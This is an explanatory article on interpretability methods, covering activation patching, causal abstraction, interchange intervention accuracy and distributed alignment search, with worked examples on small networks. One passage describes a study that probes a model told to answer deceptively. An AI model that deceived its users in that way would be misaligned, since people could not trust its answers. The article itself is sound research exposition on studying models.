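# Causal abstraction and knowledge localisation as tests of explanations of neural network behaviour

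## Explaining a network's behaviour and testing the explanation by intervening

Causal abstraction and knowledge localisation are two families of methods for testing explanations of what a neural network computes internally. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to describe the steps by which a network turns an input into an output. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) complain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers in the field have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions, and they cite convincing interpretations that later proved false. Both families of methods test an explanation by changing some numbers inside the network while it runs and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

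### Inside a transformer

Most of the experiments concern transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes a text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Given "The capital of Spain is", a good model puts a high probability on "Madrid".

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Every layer then adds its output to the vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

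Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and for every position each head computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, averages information from them according to the weights, and adds the result to the residual stream. A head can in this way bring something about "Spain" to the position of "is", where the model has to produce the next word. The other part, the MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron), treats every position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the outcome to the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the whole layer in two lines, leaving out a rescaling step:

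$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

$$h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. Since every step is an addition, the stream after any layer equals the original token vectors plus everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

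An activation is any number or vector that a network computes between its input and output. Its location, called a site, is specified by a layer, a token position and a component, such as "the MLP output in layer 5 at 'Spain'". Researchers can read and overwrite the activation at any site exactly, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain.

### What a mechanistic explanation claims

Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that one could write out a language model as a single enormous mathematical function and still not know why it behaves as it does in a given case. In their account, a mechanistic explanation identifies parts, the causal interactions between them, and the organisation that produces the behaviour.

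Suppose a model continues "Sarah walked because" with "she" and "John walked because" with "he". One explanation is that the model first works out the subject's gender, then picks the pronoun, so every name feeds into an intermediate gender value that the pronoun depends on. Another is that the network has a separate association between each name and its pronoun, with no shared gender value. Both explanations predict the same output for every name the network knows, so testing outputs alone can't distinguish them. They differ in what they predict if the gender value is switched from female to male while the input still contains "Sarah". Under the first explanation the output becomes "he", whereas under the second there is no such value to switch.

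Philosophers call this view of causation interventionism. As Millière and Buckner state it, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, when all other variables in the system are held fixed.

### Why decoding is weak evidence

An obvious way to look for a gender variable is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict gender from the model's activations. A researcher runs the model on many sentences, saves the activations at one site, and trains the probe on them. If the probe does well, the information is present at that site, but later parts of the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner compare the situation to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough apparatus might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

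Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of evidence in *pyvene*, a paper introducing a software library for interventions. They gave Pythia-6.9B, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, prompts like "John walked because", using 47 typically male and 10 typically female names. The model chose the expected pronoun every time. At each layer and token position, they trained a linear probe to predict the pronoun's gender. At the same sites, they used distributed alignment search (described in its own section below) to learn a single direction in activation space. They trained it so that copying the value along that direction from a sentence with a male name into one with a female name would change "she" to "he". The probe reached 100% accuracy at almost every site, but the intervention worked at far fewer.

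The probe's perfect score means little unless the probe was tested on names it was not trained on. A fixed template with 57 names gives only 57 distinct inputs, and a linear classifier over thousands of dimensions can separate almost any 57 points under any labelling. Barez and colleagues describe a standard safeguard, the control task, which trains the same probe on randomly assigned labels and credits the original probe only with the accuracy it gains over that baseline. Even a probe that passes may have found something merely correlated with gender, or information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. The intervention may have failed at some sites even though gender is represented there, either because one direction does not capture it or because the network can use a second copy elsewhere.

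In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that tracks the truth of factual statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had told to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of many learned directions, or "features". They ranked 16,384 features in two ways: by alignment with the probe, and by how sharply the model's preference for "True" over "False" responds to each. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common. Removing features that ranked high in both flipped the model's answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only by alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When they chose the features on one half of the data and measured the effect on the other,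 the figures were 12.2% for shared features, 8.5% for probe-only features and 1% for random ones. The gap between shared and probe-only features was much narrower in this test, so the probe-only features are better described as weak causes than as having no effect.

### The basic interventions

An intervention replaces the activation at a chosen site while the network processes an input (the base input), then lets the rest of the computation continue from the new value. Interventions differ in where the new value comes from.

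The crudest method, zero ablation, replaces activations with zero. Wu and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, processing "The capital of Spain is" with three of the numbers in the first layer's MLP output at "Spain" set to zero. The drawback is that zero need not represent "no information" in the network, and later layers may never receive it in normal use. Mean ablation, which substitutes the average activation over a dataset, is slightly more principled. A third option is to add random noise, usually to the input token vectors, to degrade the information the model receives. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the outcome depends heavily on the amount of noise, and that with slightly too little the model may still recover the correct answer.

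The remaining choice is to copy the value from a run on a different input, the source input. This is an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. The new value is one the network really does produce, and the researcher can pick a source that differs from the base in a single respect. With "The capital of Spain is" as the base and "The capital of Italy is" as the source, the procedure is:

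1. Run the model on the Italy sentence and save the activation at some site, say the residual stream after layer 8 at "Italy".
2. Run it on the Spain sentence, and when the computation reaches the same layer and position, where "Spain" stands, replace the activation with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and compare the probabilities of "Rome" and "Madrid" with those from an untouched run.

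If "Rome" becomes more likely than "Madrid", the site held the information that distinguishes Italy from Spain for this task, and later layers used it. If "Madrid" remains more likely, either the site does not matter or the Spanish value also reached the output by another route. If the model produces something unrelated, the intervention has probably just damaged the computation.

Copying a full activation vector is called whole-state patching. At some sites, its result is known in advance. The sentences differ in one word, so patching the vector at that word before the first layer turns the Spain sentence into the Italy sentence, and the output must be "Rome". Patching the vector at "is" after the last layer also guarantees "Rome", because the output depends only on that vector. Patching is informative between these two extremes, where it can show at which depth the country's influence passes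 from the country's name to "is".

The choice of source prompt determines what the experiment can find. Sharkey and colleagues note that swapping activations between prompts about Italy and France identifies the activations that produce "Rome" rather than "Paris", but not those for anything the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". A source prompt about the Louvre locates the processing of the landmark, an Italian translation locates the processing of the prompt's language, and a source prompt ending "in the country of" rather than "in the city of" locates the choice of which attribute to recall.

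### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablation shows that a part is necessary if removing it breaks the behaviour. Barez and colleagues score this as the share of the original performance that disappears. But ablation doesn't show why the part is necessary. In the pronoun example, ablating a site might ruin the prediction because the site carries gender, or because it carries the information that the next word should be a pronoun at all. An interchange intervention tests a more specific prediction, that the output will change to "he". If changing a part redirects the behaviour in the predicted way, the part is sufficient, given that the rest of the network is running as usual.

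Neither property implies the other. Heimersheim and Nanda show why with an imaginary circuit in which component C depends on components A and B, and only C is connected to the output. They compare two interventions: copying values from a corrupted prompt into a clean run to see what breaks, and copying clean values into a corrupted run to see what restores the answer.

| Circuit | Corrupted value into clean run: what breaks the behaviour | Clean value into corrupted run: what restores it |
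|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | A, B or C | C only |
| C needs either A or B | C only | A, B or C |

A researcher who ran only one of the two experiments would find C but miss both A and B in one case or the other. The "either/or" case occurs in real models. In sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", certain attention heads supply the name "Mary", and when researchers ablate them, backup heads do much of the same work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss, so the ablation showed less than a third of what the original component contributed.

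"Sufficient" also has two meanings, and Barez and colleagues use both. One test inserts a part's clean value into a corrupted run and checks whether the behaviour returns. The other replaces everything outside the part with reference values and checks whether the behaviour survives. The two tests give different results on another imaginary circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" because an early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. The neuron passes the first test because its clean value already contains the result of the head's work, so restoring that value alone brings "Prize" back. It fails the second because it must compute its value from corrupted inputs, and the model no longer produces "Prize". Real circuits rarely pass every test, and Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit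 typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour.

An intervention with no effect is even harder to interpret, because the method itself may not work. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) studied signals that predict a model's final answer during step-by-step reasoning. It also tested whether pushing activations towards a different answer could change the model's answer. The push changed the answer in none of 400 cases, so the paper draws no causal conclusion either way.

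### Two questions

Researchers put these operations to two uses. In causal abstraction, they test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, which they write as a high-level model, a set of variables with rules for computing them. A Stanford AI Lab blog post gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two, holds the subtotal, then adds the third. On the base input 1, 3, 5, the subtotal is 4 and the answer is 9; on the source input 4, 5, 6, the subtotal is 9 and the answer is 15. Moving the source's subtotal into the base computation should therefore give 9 + 5 = 14, which neither input produces alone. If researchers copy the activation they suspect holds the subtotal from the source run into the base run and the network outputs 14, that is one piece of evidence for the hypothesis. The interchange intervention accuracy is the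 share of such swaps that produce the predicted output.

In knowledge localisation, researchers start with a fact the model can recall, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle, and look for a site, or range of sites, where intervening affects that recall. Finding such a site does not explain how the model computes with the fact, and Barez and colleagues caution that a component with a strong causal effect may be only a small part of the mechanism. Every claim of causal abstraction includes a claim about location, because testing an algorithm requires specifying which activations stand for its variables. Researchers can, however, locate a fact without knowing the algorithm that uses it.

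## Causal abstraction: when a network counts as carrying out an algorithm

An algorithm for adding three numbers needs about five variables, while a network that adds three numbers may have millions of activations. To claim that the network carries out the algorithm, we need a definition of "carries out" that can relate the two. Philosophers of mind have argued for decades about the same problem in brains, namely what makes a physical system implement one computation and not another. Causal abstraction defines "carries out" in terms of interventions. Roughly, changes to the algorithm's variables must have counterparts inside the network that have the same effects.

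### Why a mapping alone proves too little

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) traces an early account of when a system implements a computation to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1967. On this account, a system implements a computation if its physical states map onto the computation's states so that the system's transitions mirror the computation's.

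Such mappings are too easy to construct. For example, an abstract machine might pass through the states A, B, A, while a rock warming in the sun passes through three different physical states. If we map the rock's first and third states to A and its second to B, the rock has run the machine. The same method works for any other machine, so by this standard the rock runs every program. Putnam himself published an argument of this kind in 1988, and John Searle published another in 1992. Philosophers call these triviality arguments because they make claims about implementation true but uninformative.

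The same trick is possible with neural networks. In most layers, each input produces a different pattern of activations. A researcher could therefore take any algorithm and label each pattern with the value that one of the algorithm's variables has on that input. The labels would then match the algorithm on every ordinary run. A probe that is flexible enough does something similar, which is one reason to distrust the perfect probe in the pronoun experiment.

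The standard reply appeals to counterfactuals. A program specifies what a machine running it would have done if its state had been different, whereas the mapping for the rock covers only the three states that occurred. In 1996, David Chalmers added that each component of the computation's state must correspond to a part of the physical system, and that the causal relations among those parts must match the computation's rules. Geiger, Harding and Icard broadly agree, and use causal abstraction to define "matching". But a 2025 theorem revives the worry for mappings of unlimited complexity (see the section on how flexible the mapping may be).

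### Causal models and hard interventions

A causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism. The mechanism is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of certain other variables, called its parents.

Geiger, Harding and Icard use the example of hierarchical equality, a task that involves seeing two pairs of objects and judging whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) also holds within the second. If the first pair is two circles and the second is two squares, the answer is "yes". It is also "yes" for a circle and a square followed by a star and a moon, because both pairs are mismatched. For two circles followed by a star and a moon, the answer is "no". Psychologists use the task to study abstract thought because it requires comparing relations, not just objects. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, but pigeons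 have not succeeded.

The obvious algorithm has four inputs, $A_1$ to $A_4$, which take the values 0 and 1 here, and three further variables:

$$B_1 = [A_1 = A_2], \qquad B_2 = [A_3 = A_4], \qquad C = [B_1 = B_2]$$

A bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so $B_1 = 1$, $B_2 = 0$ and $C = 0$, which means "no". $\mathrm{Run}(M)$ is the complete list of values that model $M$ computes in this way.

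A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. If one sets $B_1$ to 0 in the run above, $C$ becomes 1, because $B_1$ and $B_2$ now agree. The inputs do not change, so the model is in a state that no input could produce, with $A_1$ equal to $A_2$ but $B_1$ set to the value for "different". The algorithm still predicts an output in this state, but a mapping fitted only to ordinary runs gives no information about it.

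A neural network is a causal model too. Its variables are the activations, and the mechanism of each is a weighted sum followed by a nonlinear function. An interchange intervention is a hard intervention that sets activations to the values they took in a run on another input. The problem is therefore to relate a large causal model $L$ (the low-level model, here the network) to a small one $H$ (the high-level model, here the algorithm).

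### Exact transformation

The mathematics of causal abstraction came from general work on causality. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), Rubenstein and colleagues asked when two models at different levels of detail can both be right about the same system. Their motivating example, as Zhang (2024) recounts in *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*, was total cholesterol. Experiments seemed to show that raising it could both increase and decrease the risk of heart disease, because the total is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, which affect the heart differently. A total of 200 could be 150 of LDL and 50 of HDL, or 120 and 80. These interventions have different effects on risk, but a model that contains only the total represents them as the same.

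The formal condition uses two maps. The first, $\tau$, translates states of the low-level model into states of the high-level model. The second, $\omega$, translates interventions. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level one if, for every low-level intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

where $L_i$ means the model $L$ after intervention $i$. To compute the left side, one intervenes on the network, lets it run and translates the resulting state. To compute the right side, one translates the intervention, performs it on the algorithm and runs that. Both routes must end in the same place. In the cholesterol case $\omega$ sends both interventions to "set the total to 200", so the right side gives a single risk while the left side gives two, and the equation fails.

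Both maps may leave some low-level states or interventions untranslated, but every high-level state and every high-level intervention under consideration must have at least one low-level counterpart. The map $\omega$ must also preserve inclusion, meaning that if one low-level intervention includes another, its translation must include the other's translation.

This is a strict test of a given pair of maps, but it puts few limits on the choice of maps. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* leaves open how to choose among the exact transformations that a model admits. Beckers and Halpern responded in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) with a series of narrower definitions. In a $\tau$-abstraction, the state map determines the intervention map, so nobody can pair up interventions separately to make the equation hold. A strong $\tau$-abstraction must also cover every possible high-level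 intervention, which they admit is too strong a requirement in some useful cases. With Frederick Eberhardt, they later developed a graded version in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), which sets exact transformation aside as "arguably too flexible".

### Constructive abstraction

Interpretability researchers mostly use a narrower notion still, constructive abstraction, in which every high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, a long paper in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* that sets out the theory for neural networks, define it by way of an alignment. To specify an alignment, the researcher:

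- assigns to each high-level variable $X$ a set $\Pi_X$ of low-level variables, with no overlap between the sets, and may leave some low-level variables out altogether;
- gives a function $\pi_X$ that turns the values in $\Pi_X$ into a value of $X$.

These choices fix both maps. The map $\tau$ translates a state by applying each function $\pi_X$ to its own set. For an intervention that overwrites one or more whole sets, $\omega$ applies the same functions to the new values. $H$ is a constructive abstraction of $L$ under the alignment if this $\tau$ and $\omega$ satisfy the equation for exact transformation.

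Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that any alignment breaks down into three operations. One deletes the variables that the high-level model ignores and links their parents directly to their children. Another merges each remaining group of variables into a single variable. The last merges values, so that many low-level settings count as one high-level value. Merging values can improve an explanation as well as shorten it. Their example, borrowed from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, is a bird trained to peck at anything red. Explaining a peck by saying that the target was crimson would be misleading, because the bird would have pecked at scarlet too.

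How these definitions relate is still partly unsettled. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, under minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is also constructive, but *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) report no consensus on which definition suits which situation, and propose a stricter, mechanism-level one. A constructive abstraction only has to get the effects of interventions right, while their version also requires each rule of the algorithm to correspond to an arrangement of mechanisms in the low-level model.

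### An equality network worked by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a network small enough to check with pencil and paper. It has four inputs $x_1$ to $x_4$, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Every unit after the inputs applies the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which turns negative numbers into zero. The first hidden layer computes

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$$

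At most one of $h_1$ and $h_2$ is above zero, so their sum is the size of the difference within the first pair. Call it $a = |x_1 - x_2|$, and likewise let $b = h_3 + h_4 = |x_3 - x_4|$. The second hidden layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$, $a$ and $b$. The output unit adds the first two of these, which together make $|a-b|$, and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(|a-b| - 0.99(a+b)\big)$$

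An output of 0 means "true" (the two relations are the same) and anything above 0 means "false". With inputs of 0 and 1 there are four cases:

| First pair | Second pair | a | b | Before the last ReLU | Output | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | true |
| same | different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | false |
| different | same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | false |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | true |

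So the network gives the right answers. To test whether it gets them by the algorithm above, align $B_1$ with the units $h_1$ and $h_2$, and let $B_1$ be 1 when the two are equal. Align $B_2$ with $h_3$ and $h_4$ in the same way, align $C$ with the output, and ignore the second hidden layer. Then perform an interchange intervention on $B_1$, with (1, 1, 0, 1) as the base and (0, 1, 0, 0) as the source:

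1. On the base input, the first hidden layer is (0, 0, 0, 1). Hence $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, and the output is 0.01, "false".
2. On the source input, it is (0, 1, 0, 0). Hence $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and the output is again 0.01, "false".
3. Copy the first two units from the source run into the base run, which makes the layer (0, 1, 0, 1). Now $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, the last unit receives −1.98, and the output is 0, "true".

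The algorithm gives the same result. Its $B_1$ takes the value 0 from the source and its $B_2$ is 0 in the base, so the two agree and $C$ is 1. As with the three-number sum, neither input gives this answer by itself.

The intervention succeeds for every base and source, not just this pair, because the output depends on the first hidden layer only through $a$ and $b$. Copying $h_1$ and $h_2$ replaces only $a$, and copying the other two units replaces only $b$. The result is always one of the four rows in the table, all of which match the algorithm. The algorithm is therefore a constructive abstraction of the network for inputs of 0 and 1.

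It would not be one for arbitrary numbers. If both pairs differ and $a$ is the larger difference, the last unit receives $0.01a - 1.99b$, which is positive once $a$ is more than 199 times $b$. The input (200, 0, 1, 0) contains two mismatched pairs, so the answer should be "true", but the unit receives 199 − 198.99 = 0.01 and the network outputs "false". The subtracted term lets the network handle pairs that differ by moderately unequal amounts, such as 3 and 1, but for inputs of 0 and 1, $|a-b|$ alone would be enough.

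The alignment can fail when $h_1$ and $h_2$ take values that no input produces. For example, no input makes both equal to 5, but a researcher could set them to 5 while the second pair matches. The alignment reads equal units as "same", so the algorithm predicts "true". But the network now has $a = 10$, so it processes the first pair as different and outputs "false". This doesn't violate the definition, which covers only internal values that some input produces. An abstraction in this sense is a claim about how the network recombines its normal states, and it doesn't predict what happens when activations take other values.

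### Interchange intervention accuracy

Constructive abstraction either holds or fails, and a network trained on data will rarely satisfy it perfectly. Researchers therefore report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), a measure from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). In the notation used so far,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim P}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big\{\mathrm{out}\big(\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i))\big) = \mathrm{out}\big(\mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})\big)\big\}\Big]$$

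Here $i$ is an interchange intervention drawn from a distribution $P$ over bases and sources, "out" picks the output variable from a state, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 when they don't. The average $\mathbb{E}$ is the share of swaps for which the algorithm correctly predicts the network's output. If the base and the source are always the same input, no swap changes anything, and the IIA is the rate at which the network and the algorithm agree on ordinary inputs.

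Suppose someone wrongly assigns $B_1$ to $h_1$ alone in the equality network. In the swap worked above, $h_1$ is 0 in both runs, so copying it changes nothing and the output remains "false", where the algorithm predicts "true". With (1, 0, 0, 0) as the source, $h_1$ would have been 1 and the swap would have worked. Over all 256 combinations of base and source, 176 swaps give the predicted output, an IIA of 69%. Even a site with no influence on the output would score 50%. In half of the combinations, the first pair is either equal in both the base and the source or unequal in both, so the algorithm predicts no change and a swap that does nothing counts as correct. This baseline differs from task to task.

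The alignment with $h_1$ fails because $h_1$ is 0 both when the first pair matches and when it is (0, 1), so no function of $h_1$ alone can recover $B_1$. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that an abstraction does not hold under a given alignment whenever one internal value goes with two different high-level values and the difference matters.

An IIA of 100% is not enough to establish constructive abstraction. Exact transformation requires all the high-level variables to match after an intervention, whereas the IIA measures only whether the output matches. For example, in an algorithm where $B_1$ affects a variable $D$ and $D$ affects the output, swapping $B_1$ could give the right output even if the activations assigned to $D$ fail to change as they should. That swap would still count as a success under the IIA.

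The IIA also covers only the combinations the researcher samples. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues hand-built a larger equality network that compares three kinds of shape instead of 0s and 1s. It has 81 possible inputs, which gives 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and 531,441 when $B_1$ and $B_2$ come from different sources. They confirmed with code that the algorithm holds under every intervention the alignment allows. A language model has too many possible inputs to enumerate, so its IIA is an estimate for the distribution of prompts the researcher chose.

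Averaging is also a choice. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues treat the IIA as one member of a family of measures, each defined by a way to compare states, a distribution over interventions and a statistic that summarises the comparisons. One of their examples compares the last digit of a sum with the sum of the last digits, which differ by 10 whenever there is a carry. The average error is 4.5, but one could equally report that the two agree in 55% of cases, which is the kind of figure an IIA gives, or that the largest error is 10. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern use the worst case. By that standard the alignment with $h_1$ alone fails outright, which seems the more accurate verdict.

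### Language inference, 2020 and 2021

The first applications to language models were in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. According to Stanford AI Lab, Geiger and colleagues used an early version of the method in 2020 to explain why transformers generalise well on examples that combine negation with entailment between words.

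In 2021 Geiger, Lu, Icard and Potts moved on to a harder synthetic dataset, MQNLI (Multiply Quantified Natural Language Inference). Each example is a pair of sentences with the same grammatical slots, some of them empty, so each word in one sentence lines up with a word or a gap in the other. For instance, the correct label for "every baker happily eats some stale bread" and "some angry baker does not eat some bread" is contradiction, where "not" applies to the whole of "eat some bread".

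The dataset's makers had constructed it with a tree-shaped algorithm based on logic, which could serve as the high-level model. The algorithm compares small aligned phrases, such as "stale bread" and "bread", and combines the resulting relations step by step into a relation between the full sentences. Each node of the tree is a variable. To test whether the network had a matching variable, the researchers aligned the node with an internal representation and ran interchange interventions on that representation.

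Suppose the base pairs "every baker eats some stale bread" with "every baker eats some bread", which is an entailment. The source has "bread" in the first sentence and "stale bread" in the second, which reverses the relation between the two phrases. If the source's relation replaces the base's, the label should become neutral, because eating some bread doesn't imply eating stale bread. A network that stores the relation at the chosen site and uses it should therefore switch its label from entailment to neutral.

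The team tested BERT, a transformer from Google that they had fine-tuned on the dataset, and a simpler baseline network. BERT performed better on the task than any other model at the time, and *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* reports its test accuracy as about 90%. The interventions showed that BERT implemented parts of the tree, including a partial representation of the relations between aligned phrases. The baseline showed no such structure, so a network can fail the test. The complete tree cannot be an exact abstraction of BERT, because the tree labels every example correctly and BERT gets about one in ten wrong, so their outputs differ even without interventions.

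*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* suggested that the partial match might explain the remaining errors. It hypothesised that BERT would solve the task perfectly if it represented the phrase relations in full. To achieve this, the paper proposed interchange intervention training, which turns the test into a training objective by adjusting a network's weights until its outputs under interchange interventions match the algorithm's.

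In the 2025 journal paper, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues present causal abstraction as a common language for most of mechanistic interpretability, including knowledge localisation. They describe causal tracing, the best-known method for locating facts, as a test of a high-level model with three variables in a chain: an input, an intermediate variable and an output. On that reading, a claim about where a fact is stored is also a causal abstraction claim about a minimal algorithm.

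The paper also had to extend the older theory, because an alignment as defined above gives each variable its own set of neurons, and trained networks are seldom organised that way. When researchers trained a network on hierarchical equality instead of choosing its weights by hand, they found no set of neurons that stood for $B_1$ or $B_2$. They found the algorithm only after rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer.

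## Distributed alignment search: learning which direction carries a variable

Ordinary training doesn't lead a network to keep each variable in its own neurons. The next layer multiplies the activation vector by a matrix, so it can use a weighted sum of a thousand neurons as easily as a single neuron, and one neuron can contribute to several variables. Smolensky, Rumelhart and McClelland described such distributed representations in 1986. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) points out that patching a fixed set of neurons assumes the variable sits in exactly those neurons. When that assumption is false, a correct hypothesis can fail the test.

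Distributed alignment search (DAS) removes the assumption. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, motivate it with a network that computes "and" for two inputs of 0 or 1, using two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ, \quad h_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ, \quad y = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$$

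A positive $y$ means "true", and only the input (1, 1) makes $y$ positive. The obvious algorithm stores the first input in one variable and the second in another, then checks that both are 1. To test whether $h_1$ stands for the first variable, we can take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Replacing the first variable's base value with its source value makes both variables 1, so the algorithm predicts "true". The hidden vectors are (−0.34, 0.94) for the base and (0.60, 1.28) for the source. Copying $h_1$ from the source into the base gives (0.60, 0.94), so $y$ is −0.26 and the network outputs "false".

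The hypothesis appears to be wrong only because the coordinates are wrong. The weights rotate the input by 20°, so rotating the hidden vector back by 20° gives two new coordinates that equal $x_1$ and $x_2$ exactly. Copying the first of these from the source and then undoing the rotation changes the hidden vector to (0.60, 1.28), which makes $y$ 0.08 and the output "true", as predicted. The correct angle is visible in the weights in this example, but nobody knows it in advance in a trained network, so DAS learns it.

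### The procedure

DAS uses an orthogonal matrix as its alignment map. Such a matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, and its transpose reverses the operation. The procedure is:

1. Choose a variable in the high-level model, a site in the network and a number $k$ of coordinates that should carry the variable.
2. Collect pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, work out what the algorithm outputs on the base input when the variable takes its value from the source.
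3. Run the network on both inputs and multiply the two activation vectors at the site by an orthogonal matrix $R$, which starts out random.
4. Replace the first $k$ rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source, multiply by the transpose of $R$ to return to the original coordinates, and let the remaining layers run.
5. Measure how far the output is from the algorithm's answer, usually by cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to that answer). Adjust $R$ by gradient descent to reduce this error, and repeat from step 3 with new pairs.
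6. Fix $R$ and compute the IIA, preferably on pairs that played no part in the training.

The network's weights and the algorithm stay frozen throughout, so only $R$ changes. Steps 3 and 4 amount to a single formula, the subspace interchange. If $P$ is the matrix whose $k$ columns are the learned directions, and $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source activations, the patched activation is

$$h' = h_b + PP^\top(h_s - h_b)$$

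*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis. When the learned directions are the axes of individual neurons, the formula reduces to patching those neurons. When $k$ equals the full dimension, $PP^\top$ is the identity matrix and the formula gives whole-state patching.

With a single direction $d$ of length 1, it becomes

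$$h' = h_b + d\,\big(d\cdot(h_s - h_b)\big)$$

If $d = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, $h_b = (2,0)$ and $h_s = (0,4)$, then $h_s - h_b = (-2,4)$, and its component along $d$ is $(-2+4)/\sqrt{2} = \sqrt{2}$. Multiplying $d$ by this component gives $(1,1)$, and adding that to $h_b$ gives $h' = (3,1)$. The patched vector has the source's value, $4/\sqrt{2}$, along $d$ and keeps the base's value, $2/\sqrt{2}$, along the perpendicular direction $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. Neither neuron has the value it took in either run, which is normal for a distributed swap but means that the network may never produce the state $(3,1)$ by itself.

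Training one direction takes little compute. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) studies how language models link a word such as "who" to the gap it leaves later in a sentence. It trained a separate direction for every layer and token position, with 80 steps of 25 examples each. A full rotation has many more parameters. At a site with 4,096 dimensions, $R$ has 16.8 million entries, which gives training a lot of freedom to fit the answers the experimenter hoped to see.

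### Equality, entailment and addition

Geiger and colleagues first applied DAS to hierarchical equality. They represented each object as a random vector and trained a network with three hidden layers until it answered perfectly, even for objects that were not in the training data. They then tested the algorithm that uses the variables $B_1$ and $B_2$. At the first hidden layer, DAS reached an IIA of 100%, compared with 60% for the best groups of neurons found by exhaustive search and 73% for the neuron alignment closest to the learned rotation. At the third layer, DAS reached about 50%, so the two equality values were no longer separately available.

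They also tested a rival algorithm with one intermediate variable, the identity of the first object. It solves the task equally well, but its IIA stayed close to 50% at every layer. The figures are the best of three training runs, measured on the training pairs, so they somewhat favour DAS. That bias cannot easily explain why one hypothesis reached 100% and another, fitted in the same way, never exceeded 55%.

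A second experiment used a BERT model fine-tuned to judge entailment between sentences that differ in one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car". Negation reverses the relation, so "not playing sitars" does not entail "not playing instruments". The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the first of the differing words entails the second. At layer 9, with 256 dimensions for each variable, the IIA was again 100%. The best alignment with individual neurons scored 51%.

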